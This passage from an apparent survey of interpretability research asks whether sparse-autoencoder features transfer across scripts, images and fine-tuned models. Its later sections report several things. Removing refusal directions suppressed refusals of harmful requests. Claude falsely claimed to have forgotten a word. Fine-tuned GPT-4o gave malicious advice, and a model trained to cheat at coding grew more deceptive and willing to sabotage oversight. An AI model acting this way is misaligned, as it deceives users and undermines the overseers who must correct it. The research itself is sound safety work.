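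Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Each sentence had four versions, in English, Russian, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them.

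Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which features were active on the last token at each of its 62 layers. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer, of which only about 10 to 20 are active on a typical token. The Jaccard overlaps, averaged over all layers, were:

| What differed | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
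| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If each sentence activates 15 features, an overlap of 0.13 means that two unrelated sentences share three or four of them, and an overlap of 0.39 means that an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share eight or nine. The overlap for meaning alone peaked at 0.57, or about 11 shared features, in the lower-middle layers. Changing the script had the smallest effect, smaller than rewording a sentence in the same language. Karne found the same overall pattern in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B.

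*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, found a similar result using larger dictionaries. It compared 30 Serbian sentences across five Gemma models. The same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences, even though the two versions shared no tokens. Same-sentence overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other still had an overlap of 0.47. Karne argues that the model is unlikely to have seen many such pairs together, which is evidence against memorization.

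Both studies used dictionaries from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. The dictionaries' training data should therefore contain English, Russian and Serbian in roughly the same proportions as the model's. The high overlaps show that many features are abstract enough to persist when the written form changes completely, but they don't show that these features generalize to kinds of text outside the dictionary's training data.

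### Misses that the labels don't reveal

Two sentences can share many features even if the one an analyst cares about is missing, so Karne tested individual features in the second part of the study on labels. Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and looked up their labels in Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Another language model removed features whose labels described the text's form rather than its meaning.

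If a label such as "diseases and conditions" is correct, the feature should respond to the same sentence however it is written. Karne counted a miss whenever the feature did not respond. The table shows the percentage of misses at the four layers for which Neuronpedia has labels.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, reworded | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
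| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features missed the Serbian sentences about 30 percent of the time on average, four times as often as reworded English. They missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. An analyst could not tell this from the label. A feature labeled as detecting deception could match its label in English but miss a third of the cases in another script. Classifiers built on features carry the same risk, so researchers also test them on translated prompts.

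The fourfold difference probably overstates the problem. Karne selected features that had already responded to the English and Russian sentences, which gave those languages an advantage over Serbian. Karne describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this bias, because Karne used neither to select features. A miss also doesn't prove that the model failed to understand the sentence. A more general feature, perhaps one for sport, may have been active instead of the one for Olympic athletes.

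The features themselves are less sensitive in Serbian, so better labels alone would not prevent these misses. Two labeling models gave nearly the same results, and so did an analysis that included the features Karne had filtered out. Labelers could at least expose the weakness by drawing their examples from several languages, or by flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations, as Karne suggests.

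Karne's explanation is that features work best on the kinds of text the model has seen most. English is the main language of about 40 to 45 percent of pages in a large public web collection, compared with 6 to 7 percent for Russian and less than 0.3 percent for Serbian. By one estimate, about 70 percent of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. The miss rates follow the same order. But Serbian Cyrillic should be rare in the dictionaries' training data for the same reason it is rare in the model's. The model might represent "Olympic athletes" more weakly in Cyrillic, or it might represent the concept equally well but the encoder fails to detect it. Researchers could test this by training another dictionary for the same model on much more Serbian Cyrillic. If the misses became rarer, the original dictionary was at least partly responsible.

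### Why romanized text gives the opposite result

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, concluded that script matters a great deal. They used software to romanize text (rewrite it in Latin letters) in Hindi, Chinese and other languages. They then identified the neurons and dictionary features most closely associated with each language in its usual script and in romanized form. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between the sets for romanized text and for English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set.

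Karne attributes part of the disagreement to the input. Serbian readers regularly see both alphabets, but models rarely encounter machine-romanized Hindi or Chinese. Romanizing these languages therefore changes how natural the text is as well as its script. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because Verma and colleagues found the same separation in larger models that understood romanized text better.

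The two studies also counted different features, so both could measure the same model correctly and get very different overlaps. Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, including those for its subject matter. Verma and colleagues compared only features that respond mainly to one language, which excludes any feature that responds to the same concept in many languages. Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 12 features for its meaning and three that indicate Hindi in its usual script. If romanization leaves the first 12 unchanged but replaces the other three with three new ones, the overlap is $12/18$, or about 0.67, among all features and zero among the language-specific ones.

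Another experiment by Verma and colleagues supports this explanation. When they shuffled the words within sentences, the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Shuffling destroys much of a sentence's meaning but keeps its words and characters, so these features seem to respond mainly to the written form. Verma and colleagues say that script-specific parts of a model can coexist with language-neutral ones, so their results are a poor guide to whether a deception feature would still respond to text in a different script. The results do show that a feature for "Hindi" may be specific to Hindi in its usual script.

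The dictionaries may also account for some of the low overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the training data for the kinds of dictionaries that Verma and colleagues used. The Llama 3.2 1B dictionaries were trained on a multilingual web collection, and the Gemma 2 dictionaries were trained mainly on English. Both datasets probably contained little machine-romanized Hindi, so neither kind of dictionary had much chance to learn features for it. But Verma and colleagues also found low overlap among the models' own neurons, which don't depend on a dictionary, so gaps in the dictionaries can't fully explain the low overlap.

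## Do features learned from text respond to images?

Images are a cleaner test of transfer than other languages, because a large text collection nearly always includes some foreign sentences. Templeton and colleagues trained their Claude dictionaries without any images, yet some features responded to pictures that matched their labels. The researchers showed example images for four of these features, which represent the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure.

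These examples show that a feature can transfer from text to images, but not that most features do. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because their meanings were easy to state, and did not count how many other features responded to matching pictures. They also did not measure errors on images, and the examples they used to check the labels all came from the dictionary's training text. It is therefore unknown how often the bridge feature is active on a picture without the bridge, or inactive on a picture with it.

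### How an image enters a language model

Many open models that read images follow the design of LLaVA. A separate neural network, the image encoder, divides the picture into small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small learned mapping, the projector, converts each list into one with as many numbers as the language model's activations. In the simplest case the projector is a single matrix $P$, and a patch with the list $v$ becomes $x = Pv$. These converted patches, or image tokens, enter the language model alongside the words of the prompt, and every layer processes both in the same way. An analyst can therefore run a text-trained dictionary on an image token without changing anything.

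Developers train such a system on pictures paired with captions or with questions and answers. To caption a photo of a cat, the model has to produce the word "cat". Its later layers already produce that word when an activation points along the direction for cats, so the projector can reduce the loss by producing activations along that direction. But the training doesn't require this. Developers often train the language model further along with the projector, and it could then develop separate directions for pictures.

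In either case, the system has been trained on hundreds of thousands of images before anyone applies a dictionary to it, but the dictionary was trained without images. Image tests can therefore show how far a dictionary generalizes beyond its own training data, but not what happens on inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Text-trained dictionaries on LLaVA

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, in the forum post *Are SAE features from the base model still meaningful to LLaVA?* (2024), applied text-trained dictionaries of 16,384 features for a small Gemma model to a LLaVA model built on it. They used 100 pictures from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, and found the features active on the most pictures in each class. The table gives the label of the top feature for two classes and the number of pictures, out of 100, on which it was active.

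| Layer | Dolphins | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The labels fit the pictures much better in the middle layers than at the start, though not always. At layer 12, a feature labeled as cloud computing was active on 89 of the 100 cloud pictures. Perhaps this feature responds to anything called a cloud, and its label is too narrow because the labeler saw mostly texts about computing. An analyst with only the label would have wrongly concluded that these pictures were about computing.

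Chen and colleagues chose the features after seeing which ones were active, so the counts in the table are not accuracy rates. They discarded features that were active on more than 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures. They could therefore have kept a feature that was active on 88 dolphin pictures and up to 912 others.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict a picture's class from its active features. They scored it with F1, which is $2pr/(p+r)$ averaged over the classes, where precision $p$ is the share of its guesses for a class that are right and recall $r$ is the share of the class's pictures it finds. The post reports an F1 of 0.83 for LLaVA, apparently with the dictionary's features. The image encoder alone scored 0.85, and a linear probe on the single token that marks the end of the image scored 0.48.

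However, the classifier learns from sample pictures which features are active on dolphins, and it never uses the features' labels. A feature labeled "cooking recipes" would work as well as one labeled "ocean animals" if it were reliably active on those pictures. The high score is evidence that the features preserve information about the picture, but not that they keep the meaning they had on text.

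Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, extended the test to another image-reading model, PaliGemma 2, and added pictures of flowers and Indian dishes. The method that had worked well on text also worked best on images. It adds up each feature's strength over all tokens and records only whether the total exceeds 1. They call these results promising but preliminary. Their classifiers also learned from labeled pictures, so the same objection applies.

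### Language models that never trained on images

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test that left the language model unchanged. The researchers connected the image encoder CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it and trained only a linear projector between them, using about 595,000 captioned images and 665,000 further examples. The projector therefore had to use directions the language model had already learned in its earlier training.

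At each layer, the researchers took the three features most active on the image tokens, after removing those that were active on too many inputs. They asked GPT-4o whether any of the three features' labels strongly matched something in the picture. Matches rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers and leveled off around layer 18 of 26. The dictionary's reconstructions of image tokens also became accurate at about that depth.

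This is better evidence than the classification scores because it tests the labels and because the model could not have developed new directions for pictures. But CLIP had learned to match images with text, so the projector's input already reflected concepts people write about.

The result doesn't hold for every model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same late match in two Gemma models but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama, the text dictionaries reconstructed image tokens poorly at every depth, and the dictionaries' labels rarely matched the pictures. Training a projector on captions evidently doesn't guarantee that a text dictionary will work on images.

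Kravets and colleagues then trained the projector to fit the dictionary. Besides the usual loss for wrong answers, they penalized the dictionary's reconstruction error on image tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \|\hat{x}_l - x_l\|^2$$

Here $x_l$ is an image token's activation at layer $l$, $\hat{x}_l$ is its reconstruction by the text dictionary, and $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies. For one Gemma model, the share of pictures with a matching label roughly tripled on average, and Llama reached similar levels. The share was about as high on 500 images from a collection quite different from the training photographs.

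Steering confirmed that the model used these directions. The researchers took 100 photographs, selected the patches that covered one object, and added the text dictionary's direction for a different object. In 59 cases the model described the new object without inventing other details, and in 13 cases the replacement failed. With an ordinary projector, 3 replacements fully succeeded and 97 failed. The researchers also steered more abstract concepts in three examples. In one, they asked whether a dog was safe to approach, and adding the direction for danger to the patches covering the dog changed the model's answer from yes to no.

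These results show only that a text dictionary can work on images with help from developers. The method also can't supply concepts missing from the dictionary, and Kravets and colleagues note that a rare concept may activate only a broader feature. How well features locate objects depends on the image encoder. In one Gemma model, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object 93 percent of the time with the DINOv2 encoder, but only 20 percent of the time with CLIP. With CLIP, an analyst might correctly learn that a picture contains a cat but look for it in the wrong place.

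### Image features that appear too late to affect the answer

If image tokens match text features only in later layers, the match may come after the model has finished using those tokens. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Line of Sight* using LLaVA-NeXT, whose developers had trained the language model further on images. Setting all image tokens to zero at an early layer left the model unable to describe the picture coherently, but doing so after layer 12 had almost no effect on coherence. The researchers concluded that the model had by then moved the information from the image tokens to the text tokens.

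Rajaram and colleagues also built directions for object classes from the classes' names, using two methods, and added them to the image tokens. These directions changed the model's descriptions no more effectively than random ones, although directions computed from pictures worked well. They explain that text features appear at image tokens mostly in layers where the model no longer uses those tokens. A feature labeled "dog" could thus be active on a picture of a dog without affecting the model's answer. That would be good enough for monitoring, but it could mislead an analyst who used the feature to predict the answer. The test did not use dictionary features, but the 97 failed replacements with an ordinary projector suggest the same conclusion.

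Rajaram and colleagues trained dictionaries on both the words and the images in 1.2 million captioned pictures. Human raters separately described what each sampled feature responded to in text and in images. The share of features with matching descriptions increased with layer depth, but the two kinds of input remained largely separate.

The same dictionaries also failed on unfamiliar text. Replacing activations at image tokens with the dictionaries' reconstructions only slightly reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures, but replacing activations at every token reduced accuracy almost to chance. Rajaram and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the test questions being more complex than the captions and simple instructions in the dictionaries' training data.

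In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in LLaVA-MORE, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They continued training existing text dictionaries on activations from 50,000 questions about images. When they trained on image tokens, the features turned far from their original directions in the early layers but stayed close to them in later ones. Image tokens were also harder to reconstruct. The dictionaries trained further on image tokens left 3.7 percent of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 0.5 percent for those trained on text tokens, even though the image dictionaries were trained on almost nine times as many tokens.

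By the study's rough count, nearly half of its more than one million features were never active on image input. The rest are an upper limit on how many transferred successfully, since a feature can respond to images without responding to the right concept. But inactivity is not always a failure, because a feature for a verb tense or a programming language has little to respond to in a photograph. About 5 percent of all features responded to images and were also in the quarter whose directions had turned most. Roughly nine in ten of the features that responded to images were therefore outside that quarter.

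In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report a large overlap in LLaVA 1.5 between the features active when the model defines an object, such as a clock, and those active when it describes a picture of one. But they took the features for the picture from the model's written description, which probably names the object. Part of the overlap may therefore come from both texts being about the same object, rather than from the model's response to the image.

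### Separate features for text and images

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found much less sharing. They studied CLIP and three other models that place images and text in a common space, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on both. For each feature, they compared its average strength on images, $I$, with its average strength on text, $T$:

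$$\text{modality score} = \frac{I}{I+T}$$

A score of 1 means the feature is active only on images, 0 means only on text, and 0.5 means equally on both. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these features accounted for almost all of the total activity.

Many of these features had directions that barely distinguished images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain that such a feature can still look specific to one of the two because a dictionary's encoder discards low readings. Suppose a concept adds 1.0 to a feature's reading in both a picture and its caption, while everything else adds 0.2 in text and subtracts 0.2 in images. If the encoder then subtracts 0.9, the reading is 0.3 for the caption and $-0.1$ for the picture, which becomes zero. The feature looks specific to text, although the picture and the caption express the concept equally strongly. In a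 text-trained dictionary, the same effect would keep a feature from responding to pictures of its concept.

The dictionaries could still link images and text through pairs of features. For a feature $i$ active on images and a feature $j$ active on their captions, Papadimitriou and colleagues multiply how strongly the two are active together by how similar their directions are:

$$B_{ij} = \text{average}(s_i^{\text{image}}\, s_j^{\text{text}}) \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

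They call this the bridge score. For example, one feature for pictures of surfboards had high scores with a group of features for related descriptions. An analyst using such a dictionary to look for a concept would have to find and watch both its image features and its text features.

The researchers also varied the dictionaries' training data from five images per text to five texts per image. The most active features stayed much the same, but the mix changed how many image and text features each dictionary contained. Rare features, such as one for yaks, were unreliable even with the same data. Across different random starting weights, the 512 most active features had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for the whole dictionary. A feature for a rare danger would therefore be more likely to be unreliable.

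This does not contradict the bridge feature in Claude. Papadimitriou and colleagues let their dictionaries learn separate features for images, which a text-only dictionary cannot do. CLIP's training also rewards it for placing a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, so images and text can occupy separate regions. That can't fully explain the separation, because AIMv2, which generates its output step by step as language models do, showed it too.

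Training can also make features more general. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes models trained to match images with text while keeping few features active at once. Most of their features responded to related words and pictures, so the researchers could name a visual feature by the words that activated it most. The dog feature, for instance, responded to photographs, abstract logos and writing inside images. However, the models were trained on both images and text, so these features are evidence of abstraction but not of transfer from text to images.

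Even features trained on both text and images can be less precise on images. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) measured how closely each feature in Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct kept to a single concept. At layer 15, the average score was 0.869 on text and 0.492 on images. A feature for a park bench, for example, could also be active on the surrounding grass. They attribute this to the standard training method, which treats each patch as a separate token and ignores which patches belong to the same object. When they encouraged features to cover whole regions of a picture, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594 at that layer.

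## Do features learned on one model still work after the model is trained further?

Developers usually train a base model further to make a chat model, and other people then train the chat model on code, medical questions or other subjects. Each round changes the model's weights, so the same sentence can produce a different activation. Training a new dictionary for every version takes a lot of compute, so analysts would like to reuse an old one. That works only if the new model still represents the same concepts with the same directions.

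There is some reason to expect features learned on one model to still work after the model is trained further. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that further training typically takes far less computing power than the original training, so its effects should be limited.

### The splicing test

An experiment from July 2024 tested this on three open models, each with a base and a chat version. For each model, the researchers trained one dictionary on the base version and another on the chat version, using a middle layer and text from the Pile for both. They swapped the dictionaries and tested them on more text from the Pile, without chat formatting. Because the kind of text stayed the same, any loss of quality had to come from the change of model.

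Their main measurement was a splicing test, like the one Brinkmann and colleagues later ran on other languages: the chat model runs with the dictionary's reconstructions in place of its own activations at the chosen layer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens, and it rises if the reconstructions lack something the model needs. Researchers usually report the share of the loss recovered:

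$$R = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{spliced}}$ is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. With the base model's dictionary, the chat version of Mistral-7B had losses of 1.70, 1.80 and 10.37, respectively, so $R = 8.57/8.67$, or 98.85 percent. The table compares the two dictionaries on each chat model.

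| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Loss recovered (%) | Variance explained (%) | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat version | 99.01 | 69.2 | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | Base version | 98.85 | 60.9 | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat version | 95.75 | 76.1 | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base version | 97.64 | 59.2 | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat version | 99.40 | 79.1 | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base version | 25.32 | −1,499 | 219 |

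On Mistral, the base model's dictionary recovered almost as much of the loss as the chat model's own dictionary but explained clearly less variance. On Qwen, it recovered more of the loss but explained 17 points less variance. Explained variance depends on every error in the reconstruction, whereas the loss depends only on errors that affect next-token prediction. Chat training therefore seems to have changed the activations in ways that the base dictionary can't capture but that matter little for predicting web text. These changes could matter more in conversations, which are what chat training is for.

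The researchers also tried about 50 instructions with answers that the Mistral chat model had written. The model's loss on its own answers was normally 0.16. With the base dictionary it rose to 0.49, about three times as high, but the share of loss recovered was still 97.42 percent. This measure is lenient because it compares the reconstruction with zeroing a whole layer, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good.

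The chat model's own dictionary did only slightly better than the base dictionary on these answers, with a loss of 0.46. It explained 54.4 percent of the variance, compared with 49.7 percent for the base dictionary, but it had explained 69.2 percent on web text. For Mistral, then, changing the text reduced performance more than changing the model did.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found the same order in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance of base dictionaries by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little in either step. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

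### Where the dictionary fails

Gemma v1 2B is the clear failure in the table. Negative variance explained means that the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. The chat dictionary did even worse on the base model. Transfer probably failed because the weights of the base and chat models differ far more than is usual for such pairs.

The figures for the other models also exclude activations of extreme size, which made up less than 1 percent of the total. In the Mistral chat model, nearly all of these fell on line breaks or on the token that marks the start of a text. When they were included, the base dictionary explained only 32.2 percent of the variance on Mistral, and the figure for Qwen fell to −160 percent. The loss recovered dropped much less, to 98.38 percent on Mistral and 93.08 percent on Qwen.

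Fixing this problem took little extra training. The researchers trained the base Mistral dictionary on 5 million activations from the chat model, whereas they used 800 million to train a dictionary from scratch. With the extreme activations included, the updated dictionary explained 65.4 percent of the variance, close to the 69.4 percent explained by the chat model's own dictionary. The researchers did not check whether the repaired features were still as easy to interpret.

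A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to a version of Mistral-7B trained further on mathematics problems and a version of Gemma v1 2B trained further on Python code, using dictionaries from the base models. It first measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after the further training, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.96 for the mathematics model and 0.67 for the code model. The base dictionary worked reasonably well on the mathematics model and much worse on the code model, although some individual features seemed to still work even there.

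The code model was trained from Gemma's chat version, but the dictionary was trained on the base version. A base dictionary already fails on Gemma's chat version, so the training on code may have caused little of the dictionary's poor performance. The result doesn't show that training on code makes a dictionary work less well than training on mathematics does.

### What a good average can hide

A new behavior may affect very few tokens. Suppose chat training gives Mistral a behavior that appears on 1 token in 10,000, and on those tokens the base dictionary's reconstructions do no better than replacing the activations with zeros. The loss recovered would fall from 98.85 to 98.84 percent, a drop too small to notice, even though the dictionary would have missed the behavior an analyst was looking for.

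*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and one on chats. On conversations, the web dictionary recovered 95.07 percent of the loss and the chat dictionary 96.18 percent, yet the web dictionary had no good feature for refusal. The paper also tests steering on 100 harmful instructions by removing from the model the direction of each dictionary's feature closest to refusal. Removing the chat dictionary's feature suppressed refusals more than removing the web dictionary's did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

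To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text, the researchers trained two more dictionaries on Qwen's base version, one with conversations and one with web text. The base model's dictionary trained on conversations rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's own dictionary trained on web text, and it had a single feature closer to that direction. So for refusal in this one small model, matching the text mattered more than matching the version of the model. The researchers had hoped to train a dictionary once and reuse it for any task, but they concluded that this now seems much less likely.

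### Old features with new triggers

Even if a direction survives further training, it may become active on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues compared the activations of base and chat models on the same tokens and found that the cosine similarity was below 0.9 for typically 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. Base dictionaries still captured part of the change on these tokens, but the features active in the base model and those active in the chat model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, chat training mostly recombines concepts that the base model already had.

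Researchers tested this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Using a dictionary trained on the base model, they listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, for the base model and for the chat model. The two lists shared only five features. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70 percent. On harmless requests, adding the approximation from the chat model's list made the model refuse about half the time, while adding the one from the base model's list almost never did.

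The base dictionary already contained directions that could control refusal, but an analyst who had studied its features only in the base model would have picked the wrong ones. After further training, a feature's label may no longer accurately describe when the feature activates.

Good reconstruction doesn't show whether chat training also creates new concepts. Suppose chat training gives the toy model from earlier a new direction for politeness, $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. On a polite reply about nothing else, the old dictionary's earthquake feature activates at $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ and its bridge feature at $0.64 - 0.1 = 0.54$. Together, the two features reconstruct the activation with a squared error equal to a quarter of its squared length. By that measure the dictionary works fairly well, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model is representing earthquakes and bridges.

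This matters for methods that keep using an old dictionary after the model is trained further. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the same dictionary to a Gemma 3 model before and after training on four tasks, on the grounds that any change in the readings must reflect a real change in the model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also keeps a dictionary frozen while trying to prevent harmful side effects of training. Because the dictionary is fixed, a change in its readings does show that the model changed, but the labels can still misdescribe that change, as they do in the toy example.

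### Which concepts are new in a chat model

Researchers can look for new concepts with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on the base and chat models at once, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each feature has one strength $s_i$ and two directions, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$, which help reconstruct the activations of the base and chat models respectively. If the base direction shrinks to zero while the chat direction stays long, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

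Minder and colleagues showed that the standard training method produces many such features by mistake. It penalizes each feature by

$$s_i\,\big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

This can erase a concept that is merely weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 0.2 to the base activation, the feature's strength is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. A base direction of length $b$ then adds $(0.2-b)^2 + 0.5\,b$ to the loss. This term is 0.1 at the correct length of 0.2, but only 0.04 at zero, its minimum. The crosscoder therefore drops the base direction, so the concept looks new.

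The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate features, one for each model, that are active on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions. To detect both kinds of mistake, they measured how much each supposedly new feature helped explain the base model's activations. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that had seemed exclusive to the chat model failed this check.

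They then trained another crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length. Most of its chat-only features passed. These included features for stereotypes, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for harmful instructions. About 40 percent were active mainly on the tokens that mark where a message begins or ends, so an analyst who skips these tokens as formatting could miss much of what chat training adds.

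These features also affected behavior. The researchers took activations from the base model, added chat-specific features, and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens scored, while adding the other half closed 6 percent.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that the chat model uses in new contexts. Their results are therefore compatible with feature drift. A feature for harmful requests could be specific to the chat model only because the base model doesn't activate it on those requests, even if the base model already had the components of that feature.

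Other crosscoder results also depend on the method. Shi and colleagues note that in the original study, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. This gap also appeared in a toy model with 700 known concepts and a dictionary of 1,024 features, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes caused by training on a narrow task.

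### The assistant in Claude's dictionary

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the finished chat version of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model did not change between training the dictionaries and testing them. Only the text changed, because the dictionaries' training data contained no chat-formatted conversations. The feature for dialogue and assistants and another for chat bots were both active across many chat prompts. The strongest examples for the chat bot feature included people quoting their exchanges with Alexa.

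The researchers also asked Claude questions about itself and discarded features that responded to a similar question about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. Concepts from stories and online arguments had evidently become part of how the model represents itself. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring malice from these features, since a model may use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that it is itself harmless.

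Two further examples tie such features to behavior. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, a feature for harm in general contributed most to the word "cannot" in Claude's refusal. In another test, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have complied. Just before the answer, a feature for inner conflict was active. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on passages about people torn between two choices. Raising it to twice its highest observed value made Claude reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it. The feature helped the researchers explain and correct a lie they already knew about.

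### A persona that bad advice brings out

The best safety-related evidence for reusing a base model's dictionary comes from OpenAI. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car repair. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

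They trained their dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of text like the model's pretraining data. They then applied it to the chat model before and after the training on bad advice. In the second case, the model had gone through both chat training and the training on bad advice, and the text had changed from documents to conversations.

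Wang and colleagues ran both models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the chat model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these was active in documents on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, especially those that asked the model to play a villain. It was more active on a randomly chosen prompt of this kind than on a randomly chosen ordinary instruction about 96 percent of the time. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better.

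This is good evidence of transfer, since the feature kept a recognizable meaning and its effect on behavior through two rounds of further training. It is weaker evidence that features can be used to discover misalignment, because behavioral tests had already found the misalignment and the researchers used questions from those tests to find the feature.

To see how much they had relied on these questions, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each set of bad advice or insecure code instead. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and three sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an analyst reading the top 100 labels might have become suspicious. But two of the ten features that controlled misalignment were not in the top 1,000, and the researchers don't know how to pick out the important features without testing the behavior.

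The feature sometimes became more active even when the main test, a set of 44 questions, found no misalignment. It was already clearly more active when 5 percent of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when that share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating at programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test too, but other behavioral tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. These early signs are promising, although predicting misalignment before anyone has run a behavioral test would be harder.

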